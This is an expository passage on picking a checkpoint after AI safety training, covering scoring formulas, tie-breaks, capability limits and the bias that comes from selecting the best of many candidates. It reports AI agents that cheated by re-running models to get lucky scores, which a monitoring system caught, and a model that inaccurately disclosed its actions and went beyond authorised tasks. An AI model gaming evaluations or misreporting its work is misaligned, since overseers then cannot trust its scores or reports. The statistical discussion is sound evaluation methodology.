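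Ignoring the size of score differences makes a ranking harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. For BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical number was 13 with the plain mean, 12 with the median, and 22 with the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over tasks. Mean win rate orders models the same way as average rank when there are no ties. A huge gain on one task can raise a plain mean a lot, but under a rank rule it counts for no more than first place on that task.

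The weakness is again that other candidates affect the result. Suppose the developer saves two more checkpoints near D, with almost the same scores as D. They rank between B and C on jailbreaks and ahead of B and C on honesty and sycophancy. B's average rank becomes 5.33 and C's becomes 5.17, so C now ranks higher. D and its neighbours exceed the 2-point limit and could never be chosen, but including them determines which of the other checkpoints wins. Ranking only the checkpoints that pass the capability test prevents this case, but the result can still change when a borderline checkpoint passes or fails.

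Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found that a standard significance test based on average ranks also depends on which other algorithms are included. In one of their examples, two algorithms each win on ten of 20 datasets and have equal mean accuracy, so a direct comparison finds no difference. When three more algorithms are added, the test finds a significant difference between the original two. They also compared one pair of real classifiers within ten different groups of four, and the test found a significant difference between the pair in seven of the groups. They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared.

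### Scoring ten failures at once

Chen and colleagues had to change their score for the week-long runs on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which covered ten safety dimensions. They explain that the untrained model was already close to the safest rating on most dimensions, so one of these could easily stay at its baseline and reduce the plain geometric mean to zero. But the untrained models averaged 6.20 and 6.54 out of 10, which would be impossible if most dimensions were near the safest rating of 1.

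The plain geometric mean would still have worked badly. Only 116 of the 340 scored GLM submissions and 141 of the 227 Qwen submissions improved all ten dimensions. The rest, 66% on GLM and 38% on Qwen, would have scored zero, and the agents would have had no way to tell a near miss from a useless method. The replacement was a coverage-weighted score:

score = (dimensions improved / 10) × geometric mean of headroom closed on those dimensions

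The GLM winner improved all ten dimensions, so its coverage factor is 1 and its score is the geometric mean of the ten shares, 21.6%. A plain average would give 25.5%. A method that improves only one dimension gets a tenth of that dimension's share, so it can't win by doing well on that dimension alone.

But the replacement formula can score a slight regression above a small improvement. If the winner had made harmful uplift slightly worse instead of closing 9.4% of the headroom there, the formula would have dropped that dimension and given a score of 0.9 × 23.7%, or 21.4%, almost the same as before. If the winner had closed 1% of the headroom, the dimension would have stayed in the product and the score would have fallen to 17.3%. Any improvement below about 8% would have scored lower than a slight regression.

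C shows the same effect. Its coverage-weighted score is 2/3 × √(0.733 × 0.25), or 0.285, close to B's 0.302. If its sycophancy score rose by one point, its coverage-weighted score would fall to 0.209.

The study had a separate gate to reject submissions that made any dimension worse, but it counted only statistically significant drops. It rejected two submissions on GLM and none on Qwen. Harmful uplift got worse in 135 of the 340 GLM submissions and 51 of the 227 Qwen submissions, more often than any other dimension. That dimension may be hard to improve, but the score gave the agents little reason to avoid small losses.

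The flaw probably didn't affect the GLM winner, which improved on every benchmark. Mean headroom closed is still a safer score for choosing a checkpoint, with negative values included and a separate limit on how far any safety benchmark may fall. A better result on one benchmark then always raises the score.

### When equal weights are defensible

The choice of formula often has little effect on how models rank. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long documents, ranked 26 models by the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of three scores. The rankings were nearly identical, and no model moved more than three places. *FinTrace* (2026), which tests financial agents, gives equal weight to nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its judgments make up two thirds of the score. The top five models stayed the same when the judged and calculated metrics each received half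 the weight, and also when the median was used.

*E2A-Bench* shows that the choice of formula can change a model's rank sharply. One small model came 6th of 20 by the arithmetic mean of four measures and 19th by their product. *ATLAS* and *FinTrace* probably found stable rankings because models that do well on one measure usually do well on the others, so the formula makes little difference. It matters for models that do well on some measures and badly on others. Safety training can easily produce such uneven checkpoints, because it may fix one failure and leave another untouched, so a developer shouldn't count on the rankings being stable.

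The developer can check this by changing the weights. In the invented run, C beats B on mean safety as long as jailbreaks have more than about 14% of the weight, with the rest split equally. That threshold is well below the equal weight of 33%. D's lead over C means little, because it disappears once the weight on jailbreaks reaches 38.5%. E has the highest score on all three benchmarks, so it beats every other candidate at any weights.

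Removing one benchmark at a time is another easy check. B overtakes C when jailbreaks are removed, and C overtakes D when either honesty or sycophancy is removed. Sha and Zhao found that the choice of benchmarks affected the Open LLM Leaderboard's ranking more than how they were weighted, so this check may well reveal more than small changes to the weights.

Equal weights are a good default when the benchmarks have similar headroom and enough questions, the developer has grouped benchmarks that are near-copies of each other, and separate limits already rule out losses that gains elsewhere shouldn't offset. They are also easy to state in advance and leave little room for later adjustment. Unequal weights need a reason from outside the scores, such as a product whose users face far more jailbreak attempts than questions about their own opinions. Without such a reason, a developer choosing among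 A, B and C could make B or C score highest just by adjusting the weights.

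## Breaking ties, and what to do when no checkpoint passes

A rule that limits capability loss and then ranks checkpoints by safety doesn't always produce a clear winner. The top two may have the same safety score, or scores so close that noise could explain the gap. Sometimes no checkpoint passes the capability test. A developer who hasn't planned for these cases has to settle them after seeing the scores, when it's easiest to favour a preferred checkpoint.

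### Exact ties and statistical ties

Checkpoints often tie exactly on small tests because a test with n questions has only n + 1 possible scores. If two equally good checkpoints get different results on 15% of questions, they will tie about 18% of the time on 32 questions and 7% of the time on 200. Rounding creates more ties, since 77.6 and 78.4 both become 78. So does a geometric mean that falls to zero whenever one benchmark fails to improve, because every checkpoint with such a failure scores zero.

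Two checkpoints are statistically tied when their scores differ by less than the test can reliably detect, as with C and D. Suppose each safety benchmark has 400 questions and 15% of the answers change between the two checkpoints. The paired standard error is then about 1.9 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the mean of three. D leads by 1.0 point on the mean, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 3.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size, the developer would need about 3,900 questions per benchmark.

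A statistical tie doesn't show that two checkpoints are equally safe. Chang and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive, and that is right here too, because D could easily be 2 or 3 points safer. C and D have tied averages but behave differently. C is 12 points ahead on jailbreaks, while D is 7 ahead on honesty and 8 on sycophancy, and each gap is more than three standard errors.

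In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues ran 100 Petri audits on each of four deception methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The winning method scored 5.65 and one from the middle scored 5.42, where lower is safer. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.6, so the two methods were statistically tied and the audits gave no reason to prefer the winner.

### How the tie-break decides between C and D

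Suppose the developer limits the mean capability loss to 2.5 points, so that C and D both pass, and treats their safety scores as tied. Three reasonable tie-breaks then give different answers:

| Tie-break | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest step | 600 | 800 | C |
| Smaller mean capability loss | 1.67 | 2.33 | C |
| Smaller loss on the worst benchmark | 9 | 3 | D |

Mean capability loss is a poor way to break this statistical tie because the two checkpoints' losses differ by only 0.67 points. That difference is within the noise, given 400 questions per capability benchmark and 15% of answers changing. The gap on instructions is 6 points, about three standard errors, and users would be more likely to notice it.

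The loss on the worst benchmark therefore seems the best tie-break of the three, and D is the better choice. Limiting the loss on each benchmark to 3 points would have ruled out C earlier. If a developer needs a tie-break to choose between a 3-point and a 9-point loss, the main rule is probably missing a requirement.

### Rules for breaking ties

The best-known rule for statistical ties is the one-standard-error rule, which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984 for decision trees. A larger tree fits its training data more closely but may do no better on new data. The rule picks the smallest tree whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest estimated error.

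Checkpoints from one run all have the same number of weights, so the developer needs another meaning for "simplest" and can use "changed least from the baseline". With a standard error of 1.1, the band below D runs from 77.9 to 79. C falls inside it and had fewer training steps, so the rule picks C. The reason for preferring a model that has changed less is that it has had less chance to change in ways nobody tested. But the number of steps measures change only roughly, and C lost more instruction-following ability than D despite stopping earlier. The share of answers on the capability tests that differ from the baseline's would be a better measure, and the developer already has the data for it.

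When tied candidates come from different training methods, a developer could reasonably keep the one from the simpler method, which is easier to check and repeat. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of the agents' methods, and found that complexity rose over time for every alignment failure. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

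A drawback of the one-standard-error rule is that a smaller test widens the band, because its standard error is larger. The tie-break can then override larger safety differences. With 100 questions per benchmark, the band would be 2.2 points wide.

An indifference zone avoids this. The idea comes from ranking and selection, the branch of statistics about finding the best of several options. The developer decides in advance that safety differences below some size δ don't matter, then makes the test large enough to reliably find the best candidate whenever it leads by at least δ. If 15% of answers change between two checkpoints, a δ of 2 points requires about 340 questions on each of three benchmarks for a 95% chance of picking the safer one, and a δ of 1 point requires about 1,350. Adding questions makes the choice more reliable without changing what counts as a tie. This seems the better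 rule for checkpoints, if the developer can justify δ.

Better capability is usually the most useful tiebreaker, because the developer already cares about it. Published rules often use several criteria in order. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, trained models on pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the checkpoint at which the better answer had become more likely relative to the worse one on the largest share of validation pairs. They broke ties first by the improvement in how often the model ranked the better answer higher, and then by the average size of the change in relative likelihood.

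This order works well because the main criterion is a share of a finite set of examples, so checkpoints can tie on it exactly, while the last criterion is an average, on which they almost never tie. The choice of checkpoint also affected later training, because Tamine and colleagues trained on as many as nine data sources in turn, and each chosen checkpoint became the starting point for the next source.

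*Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) uses the opposite order. Its rule first selects checkpoints close to the best on two task measures, then ranks them by two measures of the model's internal state, and only then by accuracy. One of the internal measures is the distance from a target value. Two checkpoints will rarely have exactly the same distance, so accuracy will rarely break a tie.

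Researchers studying a selection rule don't need to pick one checkpoint. When several checkpoints tied exactly, Chang and colleagues averaged their test results, which kept an arbitrary choice from affecting the findings. A developer, however, needs a single model to release, and averaging the tied checkpoints' weights would produce a new candidate that needs its own tests.

A random choice gives the same result on average and produces a model that the developer can release. It suits exact ties that remain after the developer has applied every useful criterion. The developer should record the random seed before seeing the scores, so that they can't keep drawing until their preferred checkpoint comes up. A coin toss between C and D would make less sense, because it would ignore a large known difference in instruction-following.

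### How tie-breaks go wrong

The most common mistake is probably having a tie-break without knowing it. NumPy's `argmax`, a standard Python function for finding the largest value in a list, returns the first one if several tie for largest. If the list is in training order, the earliest of the tied checkpoints wins. If the list is sorted by filename, "checkpoint-1000" comes before "checkpoint-200", so the later checkpoint wins a tie between them. Even careful studies can have such a rule. When two answers were equally common across checkpoints, Chang and colleagues' agreement method took whichever came first in the stored order.

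Choosing the tie-break after seeing the results is worse, because the developer can then pick the rule that selects the checkpoint they prefer. A developer who wanted to release C could cite its earlier step or its smaller mean loss, and either reason would sound principled.

If the developer uses the confirmation set, the fresh questions meant for measuring the chosen checkpoint, to decide between C and D, it becomes part of the selection set, and the winner's score on it will tend to be too high. Chang and colleagues avoided this by saving the list of tied checkpoints before they calculated any test scores. If the developer wants more data to break ties, they should set aside a separate group of questions for it.

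Tolerance bands can create a subtler problem. Suppose that the developer treats safety scores within 1 point as tied, prefers the smaller capability loss in a tie, and has these three candidates:

| Candidate | Safety | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| Y | 79.2 | 1.5 |
| Z | 78.4 | 1.0 |

X and Y tie on safety, so Y wins on capability. Y and Z also tie, and Z wins on capability. But X and Z are 1.6 points apart, too far to tie, so X wins on safety. Each candidate beats one of the others and loses to the other. A program that keeps the winner of each comparison therefore ends with Z if it goes down the list and X if it goes up.

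Measuring the band only from the highest safety score fixes this. Only X and Y are then tied, and Y wins whatever the order.

### When no checkpoint passes

A checkpoint may fail only because the test was too small. With a 3-point limit per benchmark and 400 questions, no checkpoint in the invented run passes the non-inferiority gate, but A and B pass with 4,000. If a checkpoint's interval includes the limit, it makes sense to run more questions. The developer should plan for this in advance, because repeated testing gives a bad checkpoint more chances to pass. Allowing two tests at a 2.5% error rate each keeps the total error rate at or below 5%. At that stricter rate, A and B would still pass with 4,000 questions, though B only narrowly.

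More questions won't help when the losses are clearly too large. Suppose the developer had saved checkpoints only at steps 600 and 1,000. C and E have each lost 9 points on instructions, three times the limit. The developer now has five main options:

| Response | Result in the example | Is the 3-point limit still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline | Mean safety stays at 60 | Yes |
| Take the smallest violation | C, 6 points over the limit | No |
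| Shrink the weight update | E at one third strength, mean safety perhaps 69 | Yes, if the new model passes |
| Retrain | Unknown | Yes, if the same limit applies |
| Loosen the limit to 9 points | E, mean safety 88 | No |

Keeping the baseline is the simplest response, and the rule already implies it if the baseline is a candidate. It gives up the whole safety gain, so it makes most sense as a temporary measure while the developer tries something else.

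Choosing the checkpoint with the smallest violation follows from the feasibility rules that Deb published in 2000 for genetic algorithms, which are search programs that improve a population of solutions over many generations. Under these rules, a candidate that meets all the limits ranks above one that doesn't. If both meet them, the one with the better score ranks higher, and if neither does, the one with the smaller total violation ranks higher. Checkpoint C exceeds the limits by 6 points in total and checkpoint E by 12, so C ranks higher.

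Those rules suit a search that will continue, because they lead it towards solutions that meet the limits. They can also help a developer decide which failed checkpoint to repair. If they are used to choose a release, though, the last comparison can select a checkpoint that breaks the limit. *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* has this weakness, because its rule ranks checkpoints that fail the task filter below the others but doesn't remove them. If every checkpoint fails, the rule still selects one, when the program should return "none".

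The developer shrinks the update by blending the checkpoint's weights with the baseline's (see the section on choosing candidates). If safety and capability changed in proportion to the weights, checkpoint E with one third of its update would lose 3 points on instructions and have a mean safety of 69.3. The blend still has to pass the full test, and a non-inferiority gate would require an even smaller share of the update.

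It is better to test the weakest blend first, move up to stronger ones, and stop at the first failure. The developer can then end up with a blend over the limit only if the first such blend passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the developer instead starts with a strong blend and weakens it until one passes, each test is another chance for a false pass.

Retraining can do better than a blend because it can address the cause of the failure, for example with a lower learning rate or more ordinary instruction data. It also leaves the limit intact, as long as the developer includes the failed run's checkpoints in the reported number of candidates. The developer should also cap the number of attempts, because with unlimited retraining a checkpoint would eventually pass by chance.

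Loosening the limit is legitimate if the developer learns something new about users, such as that the product never relies on strict formatting. But if the only new information is that checkpoint E failed, a 9-point limit is just set to match E's loss. The honest course is to report that no checkpoint met the 3-point limit and to present the looser limit as a new decision.

In the Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared the agents with human researchers. On three of the seven failures that people worked on, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. To calculate how quickly the agents overtook the humans, they sometimes counted an idea that failed the check at its safety score. This is reasonable in a comparison because it favours the humans, but in a release decision it would amount to dropping the capability limit.

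The choice is harder if the developer also requires a minimum level of safety. With the full set of checkpoints, a 3-point limit per benchmark and a minimum mean safety of 80, D falls one point short of the minimum and the baseline falls 20 points short. If the baseline is already in use, rejecting D leaves users with a much less safe model. The developer should therefore decide in advance whether the minimum applies to every update or only to new products. For updates, the developer could instead require that the new model be safer than the one it replaces.

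### A human-submitted rule with fallbacks

The first section mentioned a human proposal for reducing deception, the best one submitted for that failure. It includes an unusually complete selection rule, which its author wrote before any training. The proposal aimed to stop Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, from giving in to user pressure and contradicting facts it demonstrably knows.

The proposed training would use about 1,000 examples, with some of the generated pressure prompts held back for choosing a checkpoint. These prompts fall into three families, which push the model to deny a known fact, build a request on a false premise, or ask the model to state a falsehood. The rule works as follows:

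1. For each checkpoint, measure how often the model contradicts its own beliefs in each family, and take the worst of the three rates.
2. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest worst rate, provided that it passes four checks:
   - Its loss on a set of ordinary examples has not risen materially.
   - Its answers about held-back facts remain stable, even with new phrasings.
   - It does not hedge more often.
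   - It rarely "corrects" premises that are true.
3. If the chosen checkpoint has barely improved, continue training at a higher learning rate.
4. If a capability check fails at every checkpoint, blend the weights back towards the baseline and run the checks again.

The checks target specific ways to get a misleadingly good result. A model that stops stating beliefs can't contradict them, so one check measures hedging. A model trained only to resist pressure might start contradicting everyone, so another check uses true premises. The minimum-effect step rules out the baseline and checkpoints almost identical to it, which would pass every check without being any more honest.

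The rule gives no numbers for "materially", "rarely" and "barely", and it has no tie-break. It also doesn't specify which checkpoint to blend or how far. The wording of the last step misses the case where no checkpoint passes but no single check fails everywhere, such as when one checkpoint fails only on hedging and another only on ordinary examples. "If no checkpoint passes every check" would cover that case. The two fallbacks could also undo each other if a higher learning rate causes a capability failure and the blend then removes most of the improvement. Limiting the number of rounds, with the baseline as the last resort, would fix this.

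### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

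The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name. The model had improved in other areas. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions.

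This reverses the checkpoint problem, because the new model failed on safety. But the response amounted to keeping the baseline, since the earlier GPT-6 Astra was already released. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Keeping the baseline avoids adding new risks but doesn't reduce the existing ones.

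The press reports give no figure for the bar or for how far the model fell short, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to passing. They also don't say whether OpenAI considered other checkpoints from the same training run. Mint reports that the company is working on safety and alignment before it releases Astra or later models, which suggests it may try again with Astra. In that case, the September decision will have upheld the bar only if the revised model has to meet it too.

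## Correcting for having picked the best of many

A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest safety score will usually overestimate how safe it is. Every score is partly luck, and the top-scoring checkpoint was probably luckier than the rest. This selection bias arises even when each score is unbiased. It also affects the capability gate, because a checkpoint can pass by luck when its true capability loss exceeds the cap.

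Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased (Smith and Winkler, *The Optimizer's Curse*, 2006). Similarly, choosing among machine learning models on a limited set of data can overfit that data, much as training can (Cawley and Talbot, 2010).

### How large the bias is

Suppose that N candidates are all equally safe. Each one's measured score is the true score plus an error that averages zero and has standard error s. The developer keeps the highest score, which is the true score plus the largest of the N errors, and the largest error is nearly always positive. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average excess is

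bias = c × s

where c is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten candidates and about 2.65 for 150.

Checkpoints that answer the same questions have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors is r, each error has a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it can't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero. The part of its own has standard error s × √(1 − r), so

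bias = c × s × √(1 − r)

The next table gives the bias for a standard error of 2 points.

| Candidates | c | Bias with independent errors | Bias with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

If safety training had no effect, a developer who picked the best of ten checkpoints would still see an average gain of 3.1 points, or 1.5 after accounting for the correlation. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from ten checkpoints to 150 raises it by about 70%, while cutting the number of questions to a quarter doubles it.

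Real candidates differ in safety, and the bias is smaller when they differ a lot. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t, then on average

real share of the winner's lead = t² / (t² + s²)

The lead here is measured from the average candidate, and s counts only the noise that the candidates don't share. If t and s are both 1 point, half of the winner's lead is luck. If t is 3 points and s is still 1, only 10% is luck. Smith and Winkler's remedy uses the same idea, pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them. With five checkpoints, though, a developer can barely estimate t, so the correction would be a guess.

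In the invented run, E leads D by 9 points of mean safety. With 400 questions per benchmark, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is about 1.1 points, so E almost certainly didn't come first by luck, and its score needs almost no correction. If a capability limit leaves only C and D in contention and they are equally safe, the winner's score is on average 0.44 points too high. If D is truly 1 point safer than C, the average error is 0.29 points. Both errors are small compared with a 19-point gain, but large compared with the 1-point lead that decided the choice.

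### False passes among many candidates

Suppose that ten checkpoints have each truly lost 4 points of capability, the limit is 2, and each measured loss has a standard error of 1.6. A checkpoint passes on its observed loss if luck improves its result by at least 2 points, which happens about 11% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is

1 − (1 − 0.106)¹⁰ = 0.67

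So about two times in three, the developer ends up with a checkpoint that has lost twice the permitted amount. Measuring all ten checkpoints against the same baseline answers correlates their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false pass drops to about 42%, but several false passes are more likely to occur together.

A checkpoint that gets through this way also has a measured loss far below its true loss, on average 1.2 points when the true loss is 4. The developer would report a comfortable pass, but a repeat of the test on new questions would typically show a loss over the limit.

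The non-inferiority gate works much better on these ten checkpoints. Each has about a 0.2% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 2%. The gate is less reliable for checkpoints just past the limit, each of which has almost a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call the probability of at least one false pass the family-wise error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives it as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ for N independent tests, where δ is the error rate of each. With δ at 5%, the family-wise error rate is 40% for ten checkpoints and over 99.9% for 150.

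### What selection gained in 75 fine-tuning runs

Chang and colleagues measured selection bias in the study of 75 fine-tuning runs introduced in the first section. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points, which makes selection look worthwhile. To see how much of the apparent benefit was real, they split each run's test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 splits per run.

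| Where they measured the gain | Gain over the final checkpoint | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The half used for choosing | 1.33 points | 0.92 to 1.80 |
| The other half | 0.05 points | −0.22 to 0.34 |

Almost all of the gain disappeared on the other half. The 1.29-point difference is about what the formula predicts. If 11 equally good checkpoints each score around 75% on 660 questions, the bias is 2.7 points when their errors are independent and 1.3 points when their errors have a correlation of 0.77. A correlation that high is plausible for checkpoints from one run.

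The study also tested the more common procedure of choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions. Across 60 maths runs, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers beat choosing by validation loss by 0.71 points (95% interval 0.25 to 1.22), but it beat using the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Nearly all of the 0.71-point difference arose because the checkpoints chosen by validation loss were on average 0.70 points less accurate than the final ones. A developer who reported only the comparison with validation loss would give the impression that selection had improved the model.

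With 32 validation questions, the chosen checkpoints were on average 0.31 points worse than the final ones, although the interval for that difference just includes zero. With the full set of roughly 310 questions, the chosen checkpoints matched the final ones on average. Results varied a lot across the 19 combinations of model and data, with selection helping in nine and hurting in ten.

Those maths results come from a reanalysis of existing runs. Chang and colleagues then fixed the selection procedure and trained 12 new models on commonsense questions. The selected checkpoints scored 1.05 points higher than those chosen by validation loss. They scored 0.09 points higher than the final checkpoints, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. This is good support for the earlier result, though a gain of a few tenths of a point over the final checkpoint remains possible in both cases.

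The study covers only maths and commonsense tuning on about 3,000 examples or fewer, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. It included no safety training, and the final checkpoint was always an acceptable choice. The learning rate also fell steadily towards the end of each run, so the late checkpoints probably differed little. In the invented run, the final checkpoint exceeds any reasonable limit on capability loss, and choosing an earlier one is the only way to keep part of the safety gain. The study is good evidence against trusting a gain measured on the questions used to choose the checkpoint, but it isn't evidence against choosing a checkpoint in a run like this.

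Selection bias can also be negligible. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to detect jailbreak prompts and saved 12 checkpoints in the last phase of training. They write in the main text that they chose a checkpoint on validation data, but in an appendix they call the original choice "test-driven". There they chose again using only validation data and compared that checkpoint with the one that did best on the test data. They compared them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of jailbreaks the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

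The checkpoint that scored best on the test data beat the one validation data would have picked by at most 0.001 on the three jailbreak tests, and by at most 0.019 on the tests of hate speech, personal data and toxicity. The jailbreak checkpoint originally reported scores slightly lower on all three jailbreak tests than the one validation data would have picked. There was little to correct because the main jailbreak test has 5,924 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 0.0026. By the formula, the best score among 12 equally good checkpoints would then be only 0.004 too high, even if their errors were independent. By comparison, a typical safety benchmark in the Anthropic study has about 200 examples.

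### The best of about 150 methods

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' winning score for each failure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. If each score had a standard error of 2 points and the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 150 equally good methods would look 3.7 points better than it is. The real bias is probably smaller, because scores climbed steadily over each run and only the later methods had much chance of winning. A bias of a few points would hardly matter for a method that closes 96% of the safety gap, but it would matter for one that closes 26%.

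The bias affects the comparison with human researchers more. The 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas across seven failures, or about four per failure. If every method were equally good and the errors were independent, the best of 150 would score on average 2.65 standard errors above its true value, and the best of four only 1.03. The agents would therefore appear to win by about 1.6 standard errors just because they made more attempts. Chen and colleagues say that they don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But in their conclusion they write that the agents' methods outperform the human ideas, without that qualification.

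A similar imbalance affects their attempt to train a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result that passed every gate was an alignment score of 65% in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% was selected as the highest score from a search on that audit, and the 72% presumably wasn't, so the true gap is probably wider than 7 points.

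Some agents tried to exploit the noise by running the same model again in the hope of a higher score. A monitoring system later confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those were re-runs of this kind. One agent described the tactic as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". If repeated tests of one model vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be, on average, 1.2 points above the model's true score. One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but Chen and colleagues report that no cheating attempt became a winning method.

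Rerunning a model is good practice if the agent reports the average, which is more accurate than the score from any single run. A leaderboard can enforce this by accepting several scores for the same model and displaying only their mean. An agent could still submit 20 trivial variations of one method, which breaks no rule and has almost the same effect as rerunning one model and reporting only the best score. The winning scores may therefore be biased even if the rate of confirmed cheating is low.

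The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Chen and colleagues rightly call it a validation set for that choice. If three methods were in contention, each scoring near 70% on 200 questions with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the winner's held-out score would be about 1.9 points too high. The researchers also checked the top method on the leaderboard, whatever its held-out score, and it beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. That result does not have this bias, and neither do the Petri audits in the main experiment, since nobody used them to choose a method. In the week-long runs on larger models, however, the agents were trying to raise the Petri score itself, so it is not an independent test there.

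### A confirmation set

The most direct remedy is to choose a checkpoint on one set of questions and measure it on another, the confirmation set. The confirmation set must not be used in the selection, and the developer should record the choice before scoring any checkpoint on it. Luck on the first set then doesn't affect the chosen checkpoint's score on the second. The confirmation set needs both safety and capability questions, because luck can inflate either score during selection.

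Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, used different questions to choose a checkpoint and to report its results. They trained models to understand implied meaning and saved a checkpoint at every training step. For each model, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on a fixed set of up to 600 newly generated questions, then reported its results on four other benchmarks. Choosing the highest scorer inflates its score on the selection questions but doesn't bias the benchmark results.

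The main drawback of a confirmation set is that it leaves fewer questions for selection. A developer with 800 questions per benchmark who sets half aside increases the noise in the selection by 41%, which makes the choice a little worse. The final estimate is also noisy, since a score near 75% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.2 points. The confirmation set requires relatively few answers, because only the chosen checkpoint, the baseline and the final checkpoint need to be tested on it. Including the final checkpoint lets the developer see whether the chosen one is better.

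A confirmation set can be used only once, because testing the runner-up on the same questions would be another round of selection. When there are too few questions to set any aside, splitting them repeatedly, as in the study of 75 runs, gives a reasonable estimate of how much the selection procedure inflates the winner's score. However, this method estimates the procedure's average result, and the procedure can pick a different checkpoint on each split.

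### Equal effort and repeated training

Choosing from more checkpoints for one training method than for another can determine which method looks better. Suppose that a developer picks the best of 20 checkpoints for a new method and takes the final checkpoint for the old one. With a standard error of 2 points and a correlation of 0.75 between checkpoints' errors, selection alone gives the new method an average lead of 1.9 points. The fix that takes the least testing is to compare the two final checkpoints. To compare each method together with its selection rule, the developer also needs to test 20 checkpoints from the old method, which roughly doubles the testing.

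If the effort was unequal, the developer can partly correct for it afterwards. To compare the agents' 150 scored methods with four human ideas, they could repeatedly draw four of the 150 at random and average the highest score from each draw. This works for independent attempts, but the agents learned from each other's results. A random draw would mix their early failures with methods that built on them, so the result would be hard to interpret.

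To learn whether the next training run would go equally well, the developer needs several training runs and the within-seed selection described earlier, because a confirmation set can't show this. For a 14-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues report an average gain of 5.5 points on three benchmarks in their main results, but 4.9 points when averaged over three independent runs. On one of those benchmarks, the headline score of 86.5 was just above the human average of 86.2, whereas the three runs averaged 85.1 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The method clearly still works, but the claim that it matched people on that benchmark looks less secure.

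Three runs require three times as much training and give only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. A developer making a one-off release may not need them, since a confirmation set can measure the particular model users will get. But a single run is weak evidence for a claim about a training method, however many questions the model is tested on.

### Testing many checkpoints without extra false passes

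A developer who wants to know which of several checkpoints are within the capability limit can make each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of candidates, so with ten checkpoints and an overall rate of 5%, each test is allowed a rate of 0.5%. The correction is valid however the errors are correlated. The next table shows how many questions one benchmark needs for a harmless checkpoint to have an 80% chance of passing, if the limit is 3 points and 10% of answers change.

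| Candidates | Error rate for each | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 690 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1,300 |
| 150 | 0.033% | 2,000 |

The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, but every candidate has to answer them all, so ten candidates would produce 13,000 answers per benchmark. The developer can reduce this total by choosing a checkpoint on a smaller set of questions and testing only that one on 690 fresh questions. A single test at the 5% level needs no correction. If the checkpoint fails, however, the developer has no second candidate ready to use.

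Fixed-sequence testing provides a fallback without lowering the error rate allowed for each test. The developer orders the checkpoints before seeing the test results, tests them in that order at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Every checkpoint that passed counts as within the limit.

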